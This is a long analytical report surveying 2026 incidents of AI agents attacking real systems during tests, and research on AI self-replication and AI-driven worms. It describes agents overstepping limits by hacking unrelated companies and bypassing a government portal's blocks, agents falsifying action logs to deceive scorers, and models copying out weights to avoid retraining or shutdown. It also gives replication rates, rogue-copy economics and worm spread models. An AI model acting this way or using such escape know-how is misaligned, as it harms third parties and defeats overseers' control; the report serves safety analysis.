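In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data from a working database. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

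In the second incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for such threats, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later reached the opposite conclusion, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged.

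In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were carrying out a hacking exercise based on false information. That is persuasive for the third incident and much of the second, but less so for the first. Anthropic writes that the models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account attributes that assumption to only two of the four Opus runs. The company also sees a hopeful pattern, because its newest model was the one that stopped, but it acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

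By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database.

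### Google, Meta and a German website

There is less evidence for the other companies' cases. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to a brief second-hand account in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month before that, although the report says people regard the Gemini case as the first known of its kind. The technology site tbreak says Meta reported a similar hack, but not what the agent did or to whom.

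OpenAI's agents also took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board for other agents, according to Reuters, as cited in *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is consistent with what OpenAI researchers told METR's investigators, that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

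### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case did the least damage of the well-documented incidents, but it is in some ways the most informative, because the agent was not taking a hacking test. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and opened both public and non-public files, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

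OpenAI says the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The agent's contacts with three other Australian public bodies appeared to be normal use of public information.

Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI found the case in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the intrusion either, and that its investigation will examine why. The article describes the case as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*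 (2026) later reported delays and worries in Canberra as well, based on officials' emails and texts.

### Pauses and a lawsuit

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences and for the details of the attack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published a detailed account a month later.

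OpenAI also slowed its own work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, announced in August, lasted two weeks, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model has tools in tests or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

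Despite these measures, a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The second pause suggests that the August improvements had gaps, but also that the company had become quicker to halt work.

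On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August Schneier had asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that got loose on the early internet and led to its creator's conviction. But the Act mostly punishes intentional access, which would be hard to prove against a company whose staff didn't know what its agents were doing. Foreseeability is a more promising argument, because California can point to the warning signs of late May, 27 June and 5 July.

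### Negligence or a warning

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade see lax containment and negligence in these events. OpenAI's own chronology supports this view. Its staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet seven weeks before the attack, let a suspicious test continue, and restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The company was already monitoring models' reasoning elsewhere, but not in these tests. It now says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI also says that it has used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026),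 Delangue says that following agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". Anthropic had left open a connection that either it or Irregular could have found by checking.

Many security professionals would say the attackers did nothing very new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as the new element and repeats familiar advice to isolate untrusted code and protect credentials. OpenAI's follow-up experiments support this view. When the models ran with the instructions and software used in its commercial products, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure in the same test fell by a factor of more than 100, so the company had effective safeguards that it had not used. However, a hundredfold reduction still leaves some attacks when tens of thousands of agents are running at once.

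Cotra, who helped to write the METR report, sees the attack as a major warning because of what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and many recorded that they shouldn't. They divided up the work, shared their discoveries and did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt any of them could have done alone. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments with tampering. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, though the falsified records would also mislead any person who read them.

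OpenAI's study of the research model's training also supports Cotra. Elaborate cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems became more frequent during training, and the training process sometimes rewarded them. Better sandboxes would make it harder for such a model to get out, but would leave the tendency in place. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to face its implications. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

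Negligence explains how OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and it may well decide the lawsuit. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that their instructions never mentioned, and it explains even less of the Medicare case. That agent needed internet access for its task, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped. The barrier that failed was on the Australian government's side, and the refusal the agent had just received should have been enough to stop it. Cotra's reading therefore seems the better guide to what agents will do as companies give them more ordinary work online.

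Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to calling any of this AI "going rogue". The phrase can suggest a machine in revolt, and the records contain no evidence of one. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted from their assignments and began gathering access and credentials for the group, but this was still part of a shared effort to cheat. If "rogue" means only acting against the intent of the people responsible, it fits the Hugging Face and Medicare cases well. It fits Anthropic's cases less well, because the testers had told the models to attack something and misinformed them about what was real.

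### Break-ins, break-outs and no known escape

Sourbut's categories divide the cases as follows.

| Case | Break-in | Break-out | Full escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare statistics, June | Yes | No, its task involved using the internet | No |
| Claude models and three organisations, from April | Yes | No, the testers had left a connection open | No |
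| Gemini and three companies, May | Yes | Unclear | None reported |
| OpenAI research model, September | None reported | Yes | None reported |

The Hugging Face attack came closest to a full escape, but the model itself stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents ran commands on outside machines, and software they had planted on Hugging Face's servers kept fetching new instructions that the model produced. When most of the agents stopped on 12 July, the attack quickly subsided, as one would expect if it depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to leave its test environment.

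No one has reported a full escape, but this is weaker evidence that none has happened because no one was watching closely. Anthropic found its April case in July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither the two victims Anthropic contacted nor the Australian government had noticed anything. Only Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, and it couldn't tell whose they were.

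## Whether an AI system could keep itself running without its developer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. To run without its developer's computers, an AI system would need four things: a copy of its weights, or an open-weight model to use instead; other computers that can run it; money to rent those computers, or a way to use them without paying; and a way to survive attempts to remove it. Experiments since 2024 show that agents can copy weights on machines that researchers prepared for them. There is much less evidence about whether agents could get the money, and hardly any about whether they could survive attempts to remove them.

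### Obtaining the weights

Nobody has reported an AI agent taking a frontier model's weights out of a company. OpenAI's agents probably came closest when they gained administrator control of some of the company's research servers.

An agent built on a closed model has the easier option of setting up an open-weight model elsewhere and passing on its instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told agents to copy a model from Alibaba's Qwen series onto another machine. Some agents, most often those running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it.

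In such a case, the system that gets loose is different from the one that arranged it, and usually weaker. But it keeps running even if the developer shuts down the original, and it may not be much weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro do about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agent that already runs on an open-weight model doesn't face this problem, because its own weights are public.

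### Copying onto a machine that researchers provide

METR's first tests of this ability, in 2023, also used a substitute model, requiring agents to start a cloud server and install GPT-J, an old open model. In 2024 METR described rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. Around the same time, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models could complete only a few of the necessary steps.

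Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai disagreed. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two open-weight models. eWeek reports that Meta's model copied itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 models. Each agent ran inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine. The researchers told the agent to replicate itself in a second container and gave it the login details for requesting one. The agent then had to copy its weights and scaffold across, install the supporting software and start everything. The researchers deliberately left some items off the list of required software, so the agent had to notice what was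 missing. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting and could run without the original.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best model succeeded in seven. A model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to succeed more often (correlation about 0.69).

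Pan and colleagues think the earlier tests did not bring out everything the models could do. They could not establish why, because the companies had published too little about their scaffolds and task settings. They may be right, but the Fudan task also left out some hard parts. The login service was simplified and ran on the researchers' own network, so the agent did not have to open an account with a real cloud company or pay for anything. Both containers were on the same physical server.

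UK AISI tests the steps separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) introduced its suite of 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up on new machines and staying there. Where possible, the tests use simulated payment companies and cloud providers. The institute's latest published results, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), cover 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

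Failure on these tests is more informative than success. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate, but one that can might still fail at the whole sequence. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would get through all four only 13% of the time. Rising scores therefore make replication harder to rule out, but they don't show that a real escape would work.

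In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine the relevant abilities in sequence and over long periods in real environments. Three months later, Palisade's agents combined several of them in a single run, though only for a few hours and on machines set up for the purpose.

### Breaking into the machine first

The Fudan agents had permission to use the second machine, whereas Air and colleagues made their agents break into it. They told each agent to get into a named server, find a login for it, and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. The server had chips powerful enough to run the model, and it ran a website with one planted weakness and no defences. It also stored a usable login where a successful intruder would find it. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the instructions, the weakness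 and the model. The results for the simplest target were as follows:

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
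| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so their scores measure skill at hacking and installation, not self-replication. That skill improved quickly, with Claude's score rising from 6% to 81% between models released in May 2025 and February 2026. The samples are small, though, and a result of 16 in 48 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

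The copies could make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the new copy spread to Finland, and the next one reached India, each time exploiting a different weakness. This took two hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the first instruction, and the researchers then ended the experiment. Such chains usually break sooner. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a first-generation copy produced a working second-generation copy in 9% of runs, and a second-generation copy produced a third-generation copy in 6%, again excluding refusals.

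A low success rate wouldn't necessarily stop the spread. An agent that succeeds in 6% of its attempts needs about 17 attempts on average, which would take less than a day if each took up to an hour. But this assumes that the agent has plenty of targets and that its failed attempts don't reveal it. Air and colleagues, whose agents never had to search for servers, expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding ones that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips.

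Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, likens the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also doubts that copies could spread unnoticed, because an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine. The largest Qwen model in the tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. The objection about detection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the data centres that have the right chips, because engineers there routinely move large models, as Air and colleagues point out.

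While this ability improved, two leading developers gave it less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version drops it from the list of triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Running on household devices

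A system that could run on cheap devices would have far more targets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe how Anthropic tested this possibility by linking 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and running one of Google's Gemma models across them. Such devices are plentiful and often badly protected. An ordinary botnet, Kimwolf, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

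They are also very slow. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 word fragments per second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes Anthropic's post at length. At that speed, writing a million fragments takes about a month. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack left transcripts longer than a million fragments, although these included text the agents had read rather than written.

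Zhou and Freeman also tested whether agents could complete the whole sequence of finding a device, installing a model on it and moving on to the next. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, but models with up to 30 billion weights made mistakes when combining all the steps. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to finish the sequence. It reached all eight test machines in four of five trials. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, so the company treats the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

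GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small model from Meta's Llama series on each target. This isn't self-replication by Fudan's definition, because the installed model can't do what GLM-5.2 does. Turning off that one server would have stopped the spread.

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B completed a full sequence with its own weights, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding about small models. Differences between the tests may explain this. The small models that Cybernews names in Anthropic's experiments are a 9-billion-weight Qwen and a 26-billion-weight Gemma, and Palisade's targets were powerful servers well suited to running AI models.

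Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think that replicators carrying their own weights could follow soon after, with a doubling time of days. But the forecast concerns a simplified test, and a model that passed it might still fail against properly secured devices. Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic, which sells closed models, is building a case against Chinese open-weight ones. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but it acknowledges in its own post that the tests are simplified and that small models still fail at the full sequence.

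### Paying for the computers

None of these experiments required an agent to cover its own running costs. The models in UK AISI's tests did well at obtaining money, but the tasks were simplified. In March 2026, researchers at Alibaba said they had caught an agent called Rome going outside its environment to mine cryptocurrency, according to Digi24's *Un studiu a observat cum sistemele IA se pot autoreproduce*, which cites the Guardian. This suggests that an agent could earn money by mining, but not that it would earn enough to cover its costs.

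A simple calculation shows what "enough" would mean. Suppose that each copy earns *e* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run, and that setting up a new copy costs *k* dollars. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, then *N* copies pay for *N*(*e* − *c*)/*k* new ones each day. Their number grows exponentially and doubles every

*k* ln 2 / (*e* − *c*) days,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Take purely illustrative values of $60 for *e*, $48 for *c* and $120 for *k*. Each copy then has a surplus of $12 a day, and the population doubles about every seven days. If *e* is below *c*, the copies can't pay their bills and the population shrinks as their savings run out.

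Of the three numbers, only the running cost is close to a real price. Air and colleagues report that a chip able to run their 27-billion-weight model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so $48 is a day's rent at the higher price. At the lower price, the surplus triples and the population doubles in just over two days. If the rent stays at $48 and earnings fall to $50, doubling takes about six weeks. The outcome depends on the small difference between earnings and rent, so nobody can forecast it without knowing both fairly precisely.

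A copy's potential income is the most uncertain of the three. Honest online work seems likely to earn little, because anyone can legally run the same open-weight model and offer the same service, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy would also have to get past identity checks, or pay somebody who could. Fraud might earn more, and Anthropic's researchers mention a model that scams people for computing credits. But banks freeze accounts and victims complain, so criminal income might not last. A more capable model would earn more only until its competitors had equally capable ones.

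Running costs fall as small models improve. They rise if the system has to rent through intermediaries, spend part of its time hiding, or use a larger model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, needs two chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour ($120 to $192 a day). Using stolen computers reduces *c* almost to zero. Most of *k* is then the cost of failed break-ins, and the security of the targets matters more than the price of computing.

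Shutting down copies of an AI system can shrink their population even if each copy makes a profit while it runs. In the example, a copy needs ten days to earn the $120 for the next one. If defenders shut copies down after less than ten days on average, the copies disappear faster than they can be replaced.

### Surviving removal

None of these experiments had people searching for the copies. Pan and colleagues came closest by telling agents to avoid being shut down. Some agents succeeded, but in a controlled setting. Keeping access to a machine was one of the weakest abilities in UK AISI's results.

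Air and colleagues expect the copies to outpace defenders. Each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas the security firm Mandiant reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, because an intruder can go unnoticed on a server for weeks, but a language model keeps expensive chips busy whenever it works, and their owner may well notice. Once defenders had found one copy, they could also search for similar ones elsewhere and have providers close the accounts behind them. However, the copies in Palisade's tests differed in their settings and in how they had transferred the weights, so a search for one exact pattern would miss some of them.

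The copies may not evolve to become harder to remove. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that copying a file of weights gives a perfect duplicate, which leaves no variation for natural selection to act on. In most of the paper's experiments, models instead train their offspring from a written "genome", but those models have at most 1.2 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the smallest useful agents. The copies could still change in other ways, such as by editing their scaffolds or switching to a newer open-weight model.

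### Able to copy itself, or inclined to

In the main Fudan and Palisade tests, researchers told the agent to copy itself and supplied the tools. In Palisade's tests, they also planted the weaknesses. The success rates therefore measure capability, not whether an agent would start copying itself without an order.

If a person wants an AI system to spread, the system's own inclination doesn't matter. A criminal can give the same order as Palisade did, and can rephrase it or retrain the model if it refuses, so it makes sense to leave out refusals when judging that danger. When judging the risk that a system escapes on its own initiative, refusals are evidence too. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, and the Qwen models often objected that it involved unauthorised access. This is only slightly reassuring, because the same model agreed in the other 47 runs.

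Most of the evidence that AI systems might try to keep themselves running comes from staged situations. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, versus 0.5% in a comparison group. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. These results show that models can behave this way under particular pressures, but not how often those pressures would arise in ordinary use.

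*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes two tests that put an agent under pressures a working system might meet. In one, the agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In the other, an automated process periodically shuts services down to save resources. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, a similar 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. Those agents had access to Kubernetes, software whose normal purpose includes starting extra copies of programs. An agent that makes copies there may just be doing its job, so the result is hard to interpret as a wish to survive, though it suggests that an agent can start replicating without such a wish.

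UK AISI had found no spontaneous attempt at self-replication when it published its results in December 2025. Uuk and colleagues treat replication as separate from self-preservation, which is closer to an inclination. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two replication studies they considered conflict. Palisade's experiment came too late for their review. It would strengthen the evidence that AI systems can replicate, but it would not show that they are inclined to, and it would show little about what happens outside a laboratory. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For replication, a realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying system onto the internet.

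In the incidents of 2026, agents chose and attacked real targets without being ordered to. One incident was the attack on Hugging Face. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes another, a security exercise in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. None of these agents is known to have tried to copy itself to an outside computer. But an agent that will break into another company to pass a test might also copy itself to somebody else's computer if its task looked easier to finish there.

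## How a self-spreading AI system would move through networks, and what it could damage

An AI system that copied itself from one computer to the next would be a kind of worm, and people have been defending computers against worms since 1988. Older worms had no intelligence, but some still spread to most of the world's countries.

### Worms from 1988 to 2017

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between Unix computers on the early internet. It reached about 6,000 machines by the usual estimate, a tenth of the network at the time, and most of them were in the United States. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but it kept reinfecting machines that already had it, and the extra copies slowed many to a standstill. Estimates of the cost run from $100,000 to $10 million.

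Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and also guessed weak passwords. It infected millions of computers in more than 190 countries and linked them into a botnet. Its controllers then did surprisingly little with it, so the cost was largely that of cleaning up. (One early estimate put this at about $9 billion, which is very rough.)

The NotPetya worm did more harm in much less time. It began spreading from Ukraine on 27 June 2017, after its makers hid it in an update to a local accounting program. It made data unreadable on the machines it reached, first at Ukrainian banks, ministries, newspapers and electricity firms, and then at companies in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and Australia. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, but the worm reached Russian companies too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive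 Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide damage at over $10 billion.

Each of these worms could spread only by the methods its creators had built into it. Software companies respond to a worm by publishing a patch, an update that removes the flaw it exploits. As more owners install the patch, the worm can infect fewer machines, and eventually most of its attempts fail. The defense depends on owners installing the patch. Microsoft had already patched the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited when it hit more than 300,000 computers and disrupted Britain's health service. NotPetya exploited the same flaw a month later. It also reached some patched computers by reusing passwords it found on infected machines, but it could not acquire new methods after its release.

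A demonstration in September 2026 shows how one repair can completely stop a fixed program that relies on one flaw. The security firm Calif built a worm that could take over an account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, by calling it, and then spread by calling the owner's contacts. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) reports that the team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif tried it only on three test phones, but more than a billion people use WeChat. Tencent, which runs the app, then changed the software on its own servers, which fixed the flaw for every user at once without a phone update, according to The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*.

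### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that carries an AI agent instead of a list of attacks. The agent looks for a weakness in each machine it can reach, writes an attack to exploit it, and revises the attack if it fails. Once in control, it installs and starts a copy of itself, which looks for more targets. If the machine has a powerful enough chip, the worm also sets up an open-weight model there. If not, the copy sends its requests to an infected machine that has a model, so even a small device such as a camera can help the worm spread.

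In June 2026 the team published the results of 15 trials. In each, the worm ran for seven days without human help on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. The researchers had given every machine at least one weakness. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were careless mistakes, such as leaving default passwords in place.

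| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Machines over which the worm gained administrator control, on average | 23.1 of 33 (70%) |
| Machines that ended up running a copy, on average | 20.4 of 33 (62%) |
| Attempts in which the agent identified the real weakness | 82% |
| Attempts in which it gained administrator control | 44% |
| Copying, once it had control | 88% successful |
| Longest chain of copies | 7 generations |
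| Time to reach half the network | About 5 days |

(Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure seems to come from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 weaknesses that the agent identified on average, and not by the 33 machines.)

In two-thirds of failed exploits, the agent chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in carrying it out, often simple syntax errors. The worm compensated through repetition, because different copies could try the same machine until one succeeded.

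Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training data of the worm's model ended. The worm read public advisories about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, it had a document with working instructions, so this was closer to following directions than to discovering an attack. A worm with a fixed set of attacks could not have exploited these flaws until someone wrote and released a new version, but this one could use newly published information without an update.

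The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. It had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The copying step relied on tools the researchers had written, because the model kept making errors when it tried to do the whole job itself. In the main trials, the copies also used a shared pool of chips outside the test network, so they didn't have to set up the model on a captured machine. When the team tested that step separately and gave the agent an administrator's login, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

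However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, a limit a criminal would not impose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. This seems right. It also notes that patching, cancelling stolen credentials and dividing a network into separate parts would still block the worm's paths. The trials extend the replication tests at Fudan and Palisade by requiring the copies to find their own targets, but they do not show how the worm would perform on a monitored network where most machines are well maintained.

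### How many machines a worm can hold

The standard way to think about a worm's spread comes from the study of infectious disease. Suppose that *V* machines are vulnerable and *I* of them are infected at a given moment. Each infected machine would infect *b* others per day if all the others were still clean, and defenders clean up a fraction *g* of the infected machines per day. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts land on machines that already have it, so only the share 1 − *I*/*V* of them produces a new infection. The number of infected machines therefore changes each day by about

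*bI*(1 − *I*/*V*) − *gI*.

The first term is new infections and the second is machines cleaned. The two balance when

*I* = *V*(1 − *g*/*b*),

and the worm settles at that level. If *g* is larger than *b*, no positive number of infections satisfies the equation and the worm dies out.

In a population of a million vulnerable machines, with *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.25, each infected machine stays infected for four days on average and infects two others in that time, as long as targets are plentiful. Starting from a single machine, the infection doubles about every three days at first, reaches 250,000 machines after seven and a half weeks, and eventually settles at 500,000. If defenders clean machines faster, raising *g* to 0.4, it settles at 200,000. At 0.6 it dies out, because each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average before it is cleaned.

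The model assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again the next day. Patching is better than cleaning because it permanently removes the machine from *V*. Patching may also lower *b*. If a worm tries addresses at random, patching half of the vulnerable machines halves the number of victims it finds. In the example, this would cut *b* to 0.25, which equals *g*, so the worm would eventually disappear even though 500,000 machines would still be vulnerable.

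An adaptive worm can reach more machines than a fixed one because *V* includes every machine with any weakness it can find and exploit, not just those with one particular flaw. Suppose there are ten weaknesses, each present on 5% of machines independently of the others. A fixed worm that exploits one of them can infect 5% of machines, and a single patch reduces that to zero. A worm that can exploit all ten can infect about 40%, and still 37% after the same patch. If *V* doubles and the worm searches at random, *b* doubles as well. In the earlier example, the worm would then level off at 1.5 million machines, three times as many as before.

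But working out an attack takes time, which lowers *b*. In July 2001 the Code Red worm reached 359,000 web servers within about a day by repeating one attack. The Toronto worm needed five days to reach half of an undefended 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to shorten that time. For now, defenders have days to notice a worm this slow, and even a modest clean-up rate could exceed its rate of spread.

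### The need for powerful chips

Ordinary worms can run on nearly any device, but the Toronto worm needs at least one of the machines it infects to have a chip with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most of them with enough memory. These chips are a small fraction of the billions of devices online, though still plenty of potential hosts, and many are concentrated in large data centres with professional staff.

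The trials give a rough measure of this limit. The 15 trials shared 30 chips, or two each, and the worm gained about three machines a day in each trial, so each chip supported roughly one and a half new infections a day. The worm also grew at a nearly constant rate at first, although the spread model predicts acceleration. A likely reason is that new copies added no computing power and had to share the same two chips.

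Suppose a worm spread at that pace outside the laboratory, with one chip in each suitable machine, and defenders cleaned up a quarter of the infected machines every day. A machine with a chip would stay infected for four days on average and support about six new infections. At least one of those six would need a chip too, or the worm would run out of computing power, so machines with chips would have to make up about a sixth of its targets. They made up close to that share of the test network, five of 33, but are surely much rarer in most offices. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly owners notice that somebody else is using their chips. If each of these machines stayed infected for a month, one target in 45 would be enough. The worm could also improve its odds by looking for data centres first.

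Smarter models would enlarge *V* but usually need more chips. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in every test run they completed, broke into a simulated company network that had strong security and no planted weaknesses. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the institute's caveats that it had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network was not a perfect copy of a live one. The models also did not have to evade a capable security team. These models are closed, so a worm that relied on them would depend on OpenAI.

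### People with AI tools

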